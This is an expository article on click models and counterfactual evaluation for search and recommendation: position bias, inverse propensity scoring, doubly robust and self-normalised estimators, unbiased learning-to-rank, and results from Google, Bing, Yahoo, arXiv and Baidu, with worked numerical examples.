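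The estimates from clicks differed from the editors' judgments on 20% of the pairs of pages that both covered. Editors' errors caused some of these disagreements, but many reflected a real difference in what people wanted. For "adobe", editors preferred the company's home page, while most users clicked on the link for Acrobat Reader. For "travel insurance", users preferred well-known insurers to the small specialists that the editors' guidelines favoured. Correcting for position does not remove a preference for familiar brands, because that preference affects clicks wherever the result appears.

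### Rare queries

Every model so far estimates a separate number for each pair of query and document, so it needs many people to type the same query. Dupret and colleagues found that most of their roughly three million pairs had few observations, so their starting assumptions strongly influenced the estimated attraction. Chapelle and Zhang discarded every query with fewer than ten sessions.

Discarding rare queries removes many distinct queries but little traffic. In Guo and colleagues' test data, 59,442 of the 110,630 distinct queries occurred fewer than ten times, and these made up 5.4% of searches. For queries with fewer than about 30 searches, their model predicted clicks less well than a model that assumed no position bias. They advised placing less confidence in relevance estimates for such queries until more data arrived.

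### Better at predicting clicks, worse at judging relevance

More data does not correct a model that attributes clicks to the wrong cause. The user browsing model assumes that a click on one result changes the chance that the user looks at another, but not how relevant the other result is. Srikant and colleagues, at Google, doubted that this assumption holds for advertisements. Two people may both search for "Canon S90", one to buy the camera and one to read about it. The buyer is more likely to click on both the first and second advertisements, even if both people look at both.

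To test this, they selected searches in which the user had clicked on a lower advertisement and so had almost certainly seen those above it. In these searches, an advertisement was about 2.7 times as likely to get a click if the user had clicked on one above it, after allowing for its expected click rate. Since nearly all the users had seen the advertisements, the difference had to come mostly from what they wanted.

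In a worked example, half of users look at the second of two advertisements, whether or not they clicked on the first. Users who clicked on the first are more interested in buying, but the user browsing model treats them as more likely to look at the second, which distorts its estimate of relevance.

| | Clicked on the first ad | Did not click on the first ad | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of searches | 20% | 80% | 100% |
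| Click rate of the second ad | 25% | 6.25% | 10% |
| Share who really looked at it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its real relevance to them | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Share who looked, in the model | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Its relevance, in the model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model predicts each group's click rate exactly because its errors in estimating how often users look and how relevant the result is cancel when multiplied. The simple position-based model predicts click rates less accurately, giving 10% for both groups, but it gets the average relevance right. An engineer who chose between the two by the accuracy of their click predictions would choose the one that overrates the advertisement.

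Srikant and colleagues built a model that used clicks above and below an advertisement to estimate whether the user had looked at it. On logged data, it predicted clicks better than Google's production system by all three of their measures. They then used it to adjust the production system's relevance scores, making the two million most significant changes, and tested the result on a small share of google.com searches. The adjusted system brought in less revenue and fewer clicks than the unmodified one, the opposite of what they had expected, and several rounds of retuning did not change this. The experiment covered only advertisements, and they left open whether ordinary search results behave the same way.

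Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift* (2023) that most tests of click models are weak because researchers usually train and test a model on clicks collected under the same ranking policy. An engineer who wants to improve a search engine needs to know how users would respond to a different ranking, where errors that cancelled out under the old one may no longer do so.

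### Neural click models and the 2025 revisions

By 2015 there were enough models for a book-length survey, *Click Models for Web Search*, which de Rijke (2015) wrote with Aleksandr Chuklin and Ilya Markov. The following year, *A neural click model for web search* (2016) used a neural network to learn from logs when users look, click or stop, instead of specifying these patterns in advance. Hager and colleagues say that such networks predict clicks well but may be harder to interpret. That is a serious drawback if the purpose is to extract relevance, given what happened at Google.

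A more cautious approach keeps the structure of an older model and uses neural networks to estimate its parameters. The most popular version in industry is the two-tower model, a position-based model in which one network estimates the chance that a user examines a result and another estimates the result's relevance. The relevance network can use features of the document, such as how well its title matches the query, so it can estimate relevance for query-document pairs that rarely appear in the log.

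CLAX, software that Hager and colleagues released in 2025, extends this to the user browsing and dynamic Bayesian network models. It replaces EM with gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which adjusts all the numbers together in small steps. Gradient descent lacks EM's guarantee that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but it can work through a log in small batches, while standard EM goes through the whole log in every round. CLAX processed more than a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu in about two hours on one graphics processor. Hager and colleagues found that neural versions of the more complex models could rank results better than two-tower models.

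Classifying click models by the user behaviour each one assumes has become difficult. Neural networks have no built-in variable for looking or satisfaction, and streaming services such as Netflix show rows of titles that users can scroll sideways. Kang, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces*, also show that different assumptions about behaviour can lead to the same formula. Users might look less at lower results, or they might look at everything but trust lower results less. Either way, the click rate is a number for the position multiplied by a number for the item, so clicks alone cannot show which explanation is right. Kang and colleagues therefore classify models by the relationships each model allows between things a log can record, such as whether a click can depend on clicks elsewhere on the page.

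The ambiguity between looking and trust doesn't matter when the goal is only to rank documents, because dividing by the position number corrects for both. It does matter when an engineer treats that number as a measurement of attention. The position-based model remains in wide use. *Generalized Position-Based Model*, a paper on evaluating new rankings from old logs, describes it as one of the two most widely adopted models for that task and states that it can introduce significant bias when its assumptions are wrong.

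### Click data in Google's search engine

The antitrust case *United States v. Google* made public how much a production search engine depends on clicks. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He found that Google uses query and click data throughout the search process, from deciding which pages to crawl to ranking the results. Navboost, one of its ranking systems, uses 13 months of user data, which Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. This gap matters most for rare queries, where a smaller engine may never get enough clicks to estimate anything. Because the case was about competition, the court did not need to decide how well Google corrects clicks for each result's position on the page.

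In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share parts of its search index and some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

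## Logged decisions and propensities, 2008–2015

Companies that placed advertisements and recommended news wanted to know how a new system would have performed with past visitors, but their logs covered only what the old system had shown. An A/B test can answer this question, but each test needs a finished version of the new system and typically takes a couple of months, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing.

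Data from Bing show why comparing averages in the log is risky. Users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the top one was strong, meaning that Bing expected it to get many clicks, and 6.2% of the time on other pages. But when the pages are split by the strength of the second advertisement, a strong top advertisement went with fewer clicks below it in both groups. The rates were 4.8% and 5.1% where the second advertisement was weak, and 15.6% and 18.1% where it was strong. As at Google, the most likely explanation for the higher overall rate is that shoppers click more on every advertisement. Splitting the pages helps with that distortion, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. If the system makes some of its choices at random, none of these distortions matter, because a random draw cannot depend on what the user wants.

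### Dividing by the propensity

Suppose a news site shows each visitor headline A with probability 0.9 and headline B with probability 0.1. The log covers 1,000 visits.

| Headline | Propensity | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity | Estimated clicks per visit if always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 900 | 360 | 400 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 600 | 0.6 |

A has six times as many clicks, but the site should switch to B. Dividing by the propensity estimates how many clicks each headline would have received if all 1,000 visitors had seen it. This is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which survey statisticians have used since a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. For any new policy π, the estimate is

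V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ r_i × π(y_i | x_i) / p_i,

where r_i is the reward on visit i, p_i is the propensity of the output that the visitor saw, and π(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the new policy would have shown the same output.

The proof that IPS is unbiased takes one line. Let π₀ be the logging policy and r(x, y) the average reward for output y on input x. For a given x, the expected value of one term in the sum is

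Σ_y π₀(y | x) × r(x, y) × π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) × r(x, y).

The logging policy cancels out, leaving the average reward the new policy would earn on x. Averaging over all inputs gives the new policy's true value. The cancellation works only if π₀(y | x) is above zero for every output the new policy might show.

In the headline example, dividing each headline's clicks by the number of times it was shown would give the same answers. Propensities become essential when the old system treated different inputs differently. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a 1986 medical study that compared two treatments for kidney stones.

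| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Less invasive treatment | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery did better for both small and large kidney stones but worse overall, because doctors mostly used it for the harder cases. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had surgery, a propensity of 0.24. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had surgery, a propensity of 0.77. With these propensities, IPS estimates that surgery would succeed for 83% of all patients and the less invasive treatment for 78%, which reverses the raw figures. The correction is right only if nothing besides stone size affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances. IPS doesn't depend on that assumption when a website makes random choices and records their probabilities.

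The drawback of IPS is high variance. Each click on B counts ten times, so ten extra clicks by chance would raise B's estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, while ten extra clicks on A would raise its estimate only from 0.40 to 0.41. The typical error is about 0.075 for B and 0.017 for A.

### Yahoo's news and Bing's advertisements

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this kind of estimate on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one article from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed some visitors a random article, producing a log of about 40 million events. To evaluate a new policy, the researchers replayed the log and kept only the events in which the policy would have chosen the article the visitor saw. Every article was equally likely to appear, so these events were a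 fair sample of what would have happened if the policy had run live, but with about 20 articles, replay discards about 95% of the log.

During the same ten days, Yahoo showed other visitors whichever article currently had the highest estimated click rate. Replaying that policy gave click rates very close to the live ones, for individual articles and for each day. A further test covered three systems that kept learning as they ran. Business rules could force an article onto the page at certain times, which distorted the live click rates, so Li and colleagues checked whether replay was off by the same factor for each system. In two comparisons the slopes were 1.019 and 1.113, where 1 would mean the same factor. Replay could therefore rank the systems reliably, even when it did not reproduce their exact click rates.

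Showing completely random advertisements on Bing would have been too expensive, so Bottou and colleagues randomised the reserves, the minimum scores advertisements need to appear above the search results instead of beside them. On each page, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number, between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The log covered 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of different reserves, the researchers gave more weight to pages whose random number would have been more likely under the new setting.

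The researchers compared their estimates with measurements from a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the two matched closely. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The researchers could also use the same log to answer questions they had not planned for, such as what would happen if the reserve varied with the query.

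Bottou and colleagues reported two kinds of uncertainty separately. The first comes from having too few pages, and a longer experiment reduces it. A longer experiment does little to reduce the second, which comes from reserves that the randomisation rarely produces, so the engineer has to change the experiment. This second kind grew sharply outside the range that Bing had explored.

### Clipping and doubly robust estimation

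The simplest way to reduce the variance is clipping, which limits how much any one event can count. With a limit of 5 in the headline example, the typical error for B falls by half, to about 0.037. But clipping also biases B's estimate, halving it to 0.3, so A now looks better.

Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) showed in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that, when propensities are accurate and no rewards are negative, clipping can on average only underestimate a policy's value. An engineer who relies on clipped estimates may miss a good policy that the log hardly explored, but a large overestimate is unlikely to lead them to adopt a bad one. Bottou and colleagues dropped events whose weights exceeded the limit and calculated the most those events could have added, so they could report a range.

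The direct method avoids propensities. It fits a reward model to the log and uses it to predict rewards for the new policy's outputs. These predictions vary little from sample to sample, but they can be badly wrong for outputs that the log rarely contains. Strehl and colleagues tried the method on data from an online advertising company with about 880,000 advertisements. A policy that always picked the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate had an estimated click rate of zero, compared with 1.1% for random choices among advertisements that had already appeared on the page. The zero alone is weak evidence, because IPS gives no credit for choices missing from the log, but the researchers also inspected the policy's choices and found them implausible. With so many options, the advertisement with the highest prediction tends to be one whose click rate the model has overestimated.

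Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. Their estimator starts from the reward model's prediction q and uses IPS only to correct its errors. For a policy that picks one output π(x) for each input, it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ q(x_i, π(x_i)) + (r_i − q(x_i, y_i)) / p_i ],

where the correction applies only if the logged output y_i is the one that the new policy would have picked.

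Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.5 for B. Each of the 60 clicks is 0.5 above the prediction and each of the 40 visits without a click is 0.5 below it, so the errors sum to 30 − 20 = 10. Dividing by the propensity of 0.1 gives 100, or 0.1 per visit over all 1,000 visits. Adding this to the predicted 0.5 gives 0.6, the same estimate as plain IPS. The estimate's typical error falls from 0.075 to 0.050, because only the prediction errors are multiplied by ten.

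The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, its bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the log gives B's propensity as 0.08 instead of 0.1, IPS estimates 0.75 and the reward model alone still predicts 0.5, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.625, much closer to the true 0.6. Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification data sets, revealing the score of only one randomly chosen label for each example. The direct method had by far the largest bias, while the doubly robust estimator had no bias and less variance than IPS. Its drawback is that someone has to build a reward model, and a poor one brings little improvement.

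### Choosing among many policies

Estimating the value of one policy is easier than searching for the best, because the search favours policies whose estimates are too high by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, addressed this by penalising uncertainty. Stated in terms of rewards, their method picks the policy with the highest value of

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(π) / n),

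where V̂ is the clipped IPS estimate, Var(π) is the variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets how cautious to be. The square root is the typical error from the headline example. With λ = 2, A scores 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 and B scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, so B wins. If the log had only 100 visits with the same click rates, the scores would be 0.29 for A and 0.13 for B, and the method would stay with A until it had more evidence. The drawback is that it favours policies similar to the old one.

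*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, published by Swaminathan and Joachims later that year, describes a problem that the penalty does not fully prevent. For example, a site might have 100 kinds of reader and 100 headlines, with a different ideal headline for each kind. The ideal headline earns a reward of 2 and any other earns 1. Each kind of reader visited once, and the old system chose headlines at random, so every propensity is 1/100. If a new policy repeats the choices in the log, each reward is multiplied by 100, so the policy's estimated value is at least 100, even though no policy can earn more than 2 per visit.

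Subtracting 2 from rewards of 2 and 1 makes them 0 and −1, which should not change which policy is best. But a policy that avoids every choice in the log now gets an estimate of 0, the same as the ideal policy. Swaminathan and Joachims called this problem propensity overfitting. A policy's estimate can improve because it matches or avoids the logged choices, whether or not those choices were good.

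Self-normalisation prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of visits:

V̂(π) = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = π(y_i | x_i) / p_i.

The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of rewards people gave, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The policy that copies the log now scores between 1 and 2, usually close to 1. Self-normalisation also removes some ordinary noise. If the news site had happened to show B 110 times and received 66 clicks, IPS would estimate 0.66, while the self-normalised estimate would still be 0.6.

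Swaminathan and Joachims tested both estimators, with the uncertainty penalty, on four data sets in which each item can have several labels. They simulated a log by sampling labels from a weak system's probabilities, and told the learner only how many labels were wrong. On one data set with 22 possible labels, the policy trained with ordinary IPS got 2.2 labels wrong per item when all the rewards were positive and 17.3 when they were negative, which is worse than guessing. With self-normalisation, it got 2.1 wrong in both cases. Self-normalisation without the penalty gave 3.6 errors per item, so the penalty was still useful.

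Self-normalisation has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, provided the log covers what the new policy would do. Otherwise, the estimate can mislead. Suppose a new policy shows B to half the visitors and a headline C, absent from the log, to the other half. IPS assigns C a value of zero and estimates 0.3. The self-normalised estimate is 0.6, in effect assuming that C is as good as B. Bottou and colleagues rejected self-normalisation for this reason. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) reports that it nevertheless became a standard tool but, judging by its title, favours additive corrections, which include doubly robust estimation.

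### What to record

For every decision, all these methods except the direct method need the input, the output, the probability of that output at the moment of choice, and the reward. Swaminathan and Joachims define their logs in this form. The probability can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Yahoo's editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, its learning systems changed with each batch of clicks, and nobody logged the business rules that sometimes overrode those systems. To work out a propensity a month later, an engineer would have to recover the article pool, the state of the learning system, and any business rule that applied at the time.

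Recorded probabilities are of little use if they are almost always close to 1. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) considers a system with 20 possible actions that takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. For evaluating a new policy that agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts randomly, the log is only as useful as one a hundredth the size. The paper recommends randomising among plausible actions instead. However, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) found that logs from systems that explored only promising actions gave poor estimates for other policies. How much to explore, and among which actions, therefore depends on what the engineer will want to learn from the log later.

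### Logs without exploration

Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) proved in *Exploration Scavenging* that a log can be useless for judging a new policy even if it contains many examples of every output. Suppose half of a site's readers come in the morning and always see headline A, while the other half come in the evening and always see B. The new policy would swap the headlines. The table shows two possible worlds that fit the log equally well.

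| Readers | Headline in the log | Clicks in the log | Clicks after the swap, world 1 | Clicks after the swap, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A | None | None | Every reader |
| Evening | B | Every reader | None | Every reader |

The new policy is worth 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but the logs are identical, so no method can tell the worlds apart, however many visits there are. Telling them apart depends on whether each kind of reader saw each headline. Swaminathan and Joachims note that the same limit applies to learning. Without exploration, in some cases a learner is certain to end up with a suboptimal policy, even with unlimited data.

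A system can explore without deliberate randomisation. Langford and colleagues proved that a deterministic system is enough if it shows every output often and chooses without regard to the input, for example by alternating headlines regardless of who visits. Real advertising systems use the input, but the researchers argued that these systems still explore by accident, such as when an advertiser's budget runs out. Using 20 million examples from Yahoo, they compared the same advertisements in different positions and estimated that the fourth position gets 43% as many clicks as the first. Simple averages, which are misleading here as they are in search, gave 27%.

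Strehl and colleagues extended this to systems whose choices depend on the input, provided that the systems change over time. If a page always shows advertisement A on Monday and always B on Tuesday, with equal traffic, then each has a propensity of 0.5 over the two days. This works only if Monday's visitors resemble Tuesday's and the change wasn't a response to the clicks being analysed. Strehl and colleagues concluded that no estimator works in general for systems that both use the input and adapt to past feedback. In a later version of the paper, they still tested their method on a log from such a system at Yahoo, and the estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of clipping limits. The method also needs similar inputs to recur while the system changes, which is common for popular web pages but much less common for sentences submitted for translation.

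## Correcting clicks to train rankings, 2016–2026

A search engine usually gives everyone who types the same query the same ranking, so its log looks like that of a system that never explores. But some users read further down the results than others. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) used this variation to make up for the system's lack of randomness. It weighted each click by the inverse of its propensity, which is the probability that the user looked at the result.

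Dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at the result only requires that users sometimes look at each relevant result, which they may do even if the list never changes. The more obvious method treats a whole ranking as one output and divides by the probability that the old engine showed exactly that ranking. Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, explains that this fails because there are too many possible rankings. There are about nine billion ways to fill five places from 100 documents. The old engine would have to show each of them occasionally, and a click on any one would get an enormous weight.

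### Weighting each click

Let p_k be the probability that a user looks at rank k. Suppose for now that users click on a result exactly when they look at it and it is relevant to them. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the ranks of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. From one logged search, the estimated total for a new ranking is

L̂ = Σ rank(d) / p_k(d), summed over the clicked results d,

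where rank(d) is the place of d in the new ranking and k(d) is its place in the old one.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary IPS. A relevant result gets a click with probability p_k(d), and the click adds rank(d) / p_k(d) to the estimate. On average the result adds p_k(d) × rank(d) / p_k(d) = rank(d), which is also what it adds to the true total. An irrelevant result adds nothing to the estimate or the true total. The estimate is therefore unbiased if p_k(d) is above zero for every relevant result.

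Unclicked results need no label for the same reason. A missing click may mean that the user rejected the result or never saw it, and the log doesn't record which. An irrelevant result adds nothing to the true total anyway. If the result was relevant but the user never saw it, the extra weight on clicks from users who did see such results makes up for the missing click.

In the earlier example, document A has a relevance of 0.4 and is at rank 1, where everyone looks. Document B has a relevance of 0.6 and is at rank 2, where half of users look. In 1,000 searches, A gets 400 clicks, each with a weight of 1, and B gets 300 clicks, each with a weight of 2.

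| New ranking | Average total without weights | Average total with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | (400 × 1 + 300 × 2) / 1,000 = 1.0 | (400 × 1 + 600 × 2) / 1,000 = 1.6 |
| B first, A second | (300 × 1 + 400 × 2) / 1,000 = 1.1 | (600 × 1 + 400 × 2) / 1,000 = 1.4 |

Weighting the clicks reverses the result, so the new order looks better than the old one. A click model would give the same result, but it would need many searches for the same query to estimate each document's relevance. This method weights each click separately, so the 1,000 searches could all be for different queries. That makes it usable for searching personal collections, where queries rarely repeat.

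To train a ranking function, Joachims and colleagues added the weights to the ranking support vector machine of 2002. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_j (1/p_j) Σ_d ξ_jd,

where j runs over the n clicks and d over the other candidates for the query, typically a few hundred. As before, the slack ξ_jd measures how far the clicked result falls short of a 1-point lead over a candidate. A candidate that outscores the clicked result has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is never less than the number of candidates ranked above the click. Reducing the slack therefore tends to move the clicked result up.

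Under the 2002 rule, a learner could satisfy every preference by reversing the ranking. That no longer works, because a click on the first result now counts as a preference for that result over every result below it.

Real users also make mistakes. Suppose that, after looking, they click on relevant results with probability ε₊ and on irrelevant ones with a lower probability ε₋. The estimate then averages

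(ε₊ − ε₋) × true total + ε₋ × sum of all ranks.

The ranks of ten results add up to 55 in any order, so these mistakes do not change which ranking scores best. The argument fails if users make more mistakes at some ranks than at others.

### Simulated clicks and a live test

Joachims and colleagues ran their simulations on Yahoo search data in which experts had judged the relevance of results. They trained a weak "production" ranker on 1% of the judgments and simulated users who clicked on its rankings. These users always looked at the first result, looked at the second with probability 1/2, and so on down to 1/10 for the tenth. They clicked on every relevant result they looked at and on 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of clicks were on irrelevant results.

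As the number of clicks grew, the weighted learner approached the quality of one trained on all the expert judgments. The unweighted learner hardly improved, even with five times as many clicks, because most of its error came from bias. On small data sets the unweighted learner did better because a few heavily weighted clicks can skew the weighted one, though clipping the weights helped.

These simulated users behaved as the correction assumed, except in one test where the assumed propensities were wrong. The learner still performed well when the propensities assumed for low ranks were too high, but propensities that were too low could hurt its performance by giving too much weight to rare clicks.

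The live test ran on a search engine for scientific articles. In a summary with the same title, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2018) identify it as arXiv's full-text search. Its ranking function had 1,000 features with hand-set weights. The researchers collected 7,192 clicks over 21 days and spent another seven days measuring how a result's position affected whether users looked at it. The smallest propensity was about 0.12, so no click counted more than about eight times as much as a click at rank 1. The researchers then compared rankings by interleaving.

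| Weighted learner against | Queries won | Queries lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Same learner without weights | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The comparison with the unweighted learner is more informative because the two learners differed only in the correction.

### Estimating who looked

The method depends on knowing how often users look at each rank. Only the ratios between these propensities matter, since doubling them all would halve every estimate without changing the order of the rankings. Showing some users the results in random order measures these ratios directly but gives those users a bad page.

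Joachims and colleagues instead swapped the top result with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21 and compared the top result's click rates in the two positions. This assumes users who look at a result are equally likely to click it in either position.

An engineer may be able to use swaps that have already happened instead of running a new experiment. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, called intervention harvesting. If one version of a ranker put a page third and another put it fifth, the page's two click rates give the same information as a deliberate swap. The method assumes that the page's move was unrelated to its relevance at the time. This holds in an A/B test that assigns users at random, but not when a ranker moves a football club's page up on match days, because more people want the page then.

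Other methods estimate a document's relevance together with the chance that users look at its rank. Xuanhui Wang and colleagues introduced regression EM in 2018. It alternates between the two estimates, as click models do, but predicts relevance from a document's features, so it can compare similar documents at different ranks. Qingyao Ai and colleagues published the dual learning algorithm the same year. It applies inverse weighting twice, dividing clicks by the estimated chance of a look to learn relevance, and by the estimated relevance to learn how often users look at each rank.

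Joint estimation assumes that the log contains enough variation to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the document. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out what this requires in two-tower models, which predict click probability from the sum θ_k + γ_d, where θ_k depends on the rank and γ_d on the document. As with other click models, the log cannot separate these numbers if every document stays at one rank. A document that appears at two ranks makes it possible to estimate the difference between those ranks' effects. If documents move between ranks 1 and 2 and between ranks 3 and 4, but never from one pair to the other, the log determines the difference within each pair but not between the pairs.

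Hager and colleagues proved that similar documents can provide the same link if the predicted relevance changes smoothly with the features. In a simulation where the ranking never changed, models that used features recovered the position effect, but a model with a separate number for each document did not. However, adding features makes any two documents less alike, which can break the link.

### Results never shown and trust in high ranks

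If a page has room for only five results, nobody can look at the sixth. Its propensity is zero, and weighting cannot recover clicks that never happened. In 2020 Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke proposed a solution for engines that vary their rankings at random. They averaged the chance of a look over all the places the engine might have given the document:

ρ_d = Σ_k π₀(k | d) × p_k.

Suppose the engine shows a document at rank 5 in half of 1,000 searches and leaves it off the page in the rest. A fifth of users look at rank 5, and the document's relevance is 0.6, so it gets 500 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 60 clicks. Weighting each click by 1/0.2 = 5 gives an estimated relevance of only 60 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.3. Averaged over all 1,000 searches, the propensity is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so each click gets a weight of 10 and the estimate is 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6, which is correct. This correction doesn't work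 if the engine never shows the document.

Trust bias violates the assumption that users make mistakes equally often at every rank. Aman Agarwal and colleagues proposed a model of it in 2019, and Ali Vardasbi and colleagues rewrote it the following year as

P(click at rank k) = α_k × R + β_k,

where R is the probability that the document is relevant. An irrelevant result gets clicks at the rate β_k and a relevant one at the rate α_k + β_k. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, use values based on Agarwal's measurements.

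| Rank | α | β | Clicks on an irrelevant result | Clicks on a relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 65% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 26% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 15% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 11% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 8% | 60% |

Division alone cannot correct for clicks on irrelevant results. An irrelevant result at rank 1 should have a corrected value of zero, but dividing its 65% click rate by any positive number gives more than zero. The affine correction of Vardasbi and colleagues first subtracts β_k and then divides by α_k. At rank 1, where α is 0.35 and β is 0.65, 79% of users click a document with a relevance of 0.4 (0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 = 0.79). The correction recovers that relevance, since (0.79 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.4.

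This correction has to count unclicked results, which can be ignored only when there is no trust bias. At rank 1, a click counts as (1 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 1, and a missing click counts as (0 − 0.65) / 0.35 = −1.86. The negative value makes sense because, with these numbers, users always click on a relevant result at rank 1.

Large weights still make the estimates vary a lot. The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem for advertisements and news, but it needs to know which action the system took. In search, the corresponding event is a user's look, which the log does not record. Oosterhuis's solution is to compare each click with the click rate expected at that rank. For one document over N searches, the estimated relevance is

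R̂ + (1/N) Σ (c_i − α_k R̂ − β_k) / ρ_d,

where R̂ is a model's prediction of the relevance, and c_i is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model predicts a relevance of 0.5 for document B, and there is no trust bias. Half of users look at B, so it should get 250 clicks in 1,000 searches. It gets 300, 50 more than predicted. Dividing those 50 clicks by 0.5, the share of users who look, gives 100, or 0.1 per search, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. If the values of α and β are right, the estimate is unbiased for any document with either a correct propensity or a correct prediction. For documents that the engine never showed, the estimate relies on the prediction alone.

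In every simulation with five displayed results, Oosterhuis's method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what IPS achieved with a billion. Gupta and colleagues also found that it learned much faster. But with fewer than about 100,000 searches, it produced rankings much worse than those of the engine that had collected the clicks, probably because the predictions were still poor.

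### Disappointing results at Baidu

Apart from small live tests, most of this evidence came from simulations in which the researchers chose how the simulated users behaved. In 2022 Lixin Zou and colleagues released data on more than 1.2 billion searches from Baidu, along with expert judgments of about 400,000 results. They tried four correction methods, and overall none did significantly better than training on raw clicks.

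Hager and colleagues had reasons to doubt this finding. A random ordering of the judged results scored higher than all of the original models. The original test of IPS used propensities copied from a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's clicks. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as entries with only a dash for a title. For their own study, Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the propensities from the data, and tuned every method on about 1.8 million searches.

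The table shows their results using document features from a language model they trained on Baidu clicks. Experts judged the results for 6,985 queries, and the ranking score gives more credit for putting the results judged good near the top. A pointwise learner fits each result's clicks separately, while a listwise learner compares all the results on a page. LambdaRank prioritizes the pairs of results whose order most affects the ranking score.

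| Training method | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 6.69 | – |
| Pointwise | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Pointwise | IPS | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Pointwise | Regression EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| Listwise | None | 7.84 | – |
| Listwise | IPS | 7.89 | – |
| Listwise | Dual learning | 7.89 | – |
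| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | – |
| BM25, without clicks | – | 9.54 | – |

Every pointwise correction improved the click predictions, but the ranking score went up by at most 0.11 and sometimes fell. Switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank, without any correction, raised it by almost 0.7. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, beat every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score as an input.

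The corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues used them to train the language model itself, but some of them lowered the score. With pointwise training, the two-tower method raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while IPS lowered it to 6.30. With listwise training, the score was 8.48 without a correction, 7.80 with dual learning and 7.45 with IPS.

These results do not directly contradict the arXiv test, in which users chose between rankings. At Baidu, experts judged the search results, and researchers working from a fixed data set cannot show users new rankings. But as with Google's advertisements, better click predictions did not guarantee a better system.

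### Competing explanations

Regression EM and three forms of intervention harvesting all found a strong position bias among Baidu's users, with similar estimates. Hager and colleagues therefore reject the simplest explanation, that there was no such bias to correct. They also take this agreement as a sign that the log contains enough variation to separate whether users looked at a result from whether it was relevant. That argument is weaker than it seems, because they suspect that documents changed rank mostly when Baidu's algorithm responded to information missing from the data. If so, the same hidden cause could have misled all four methods in the same way.

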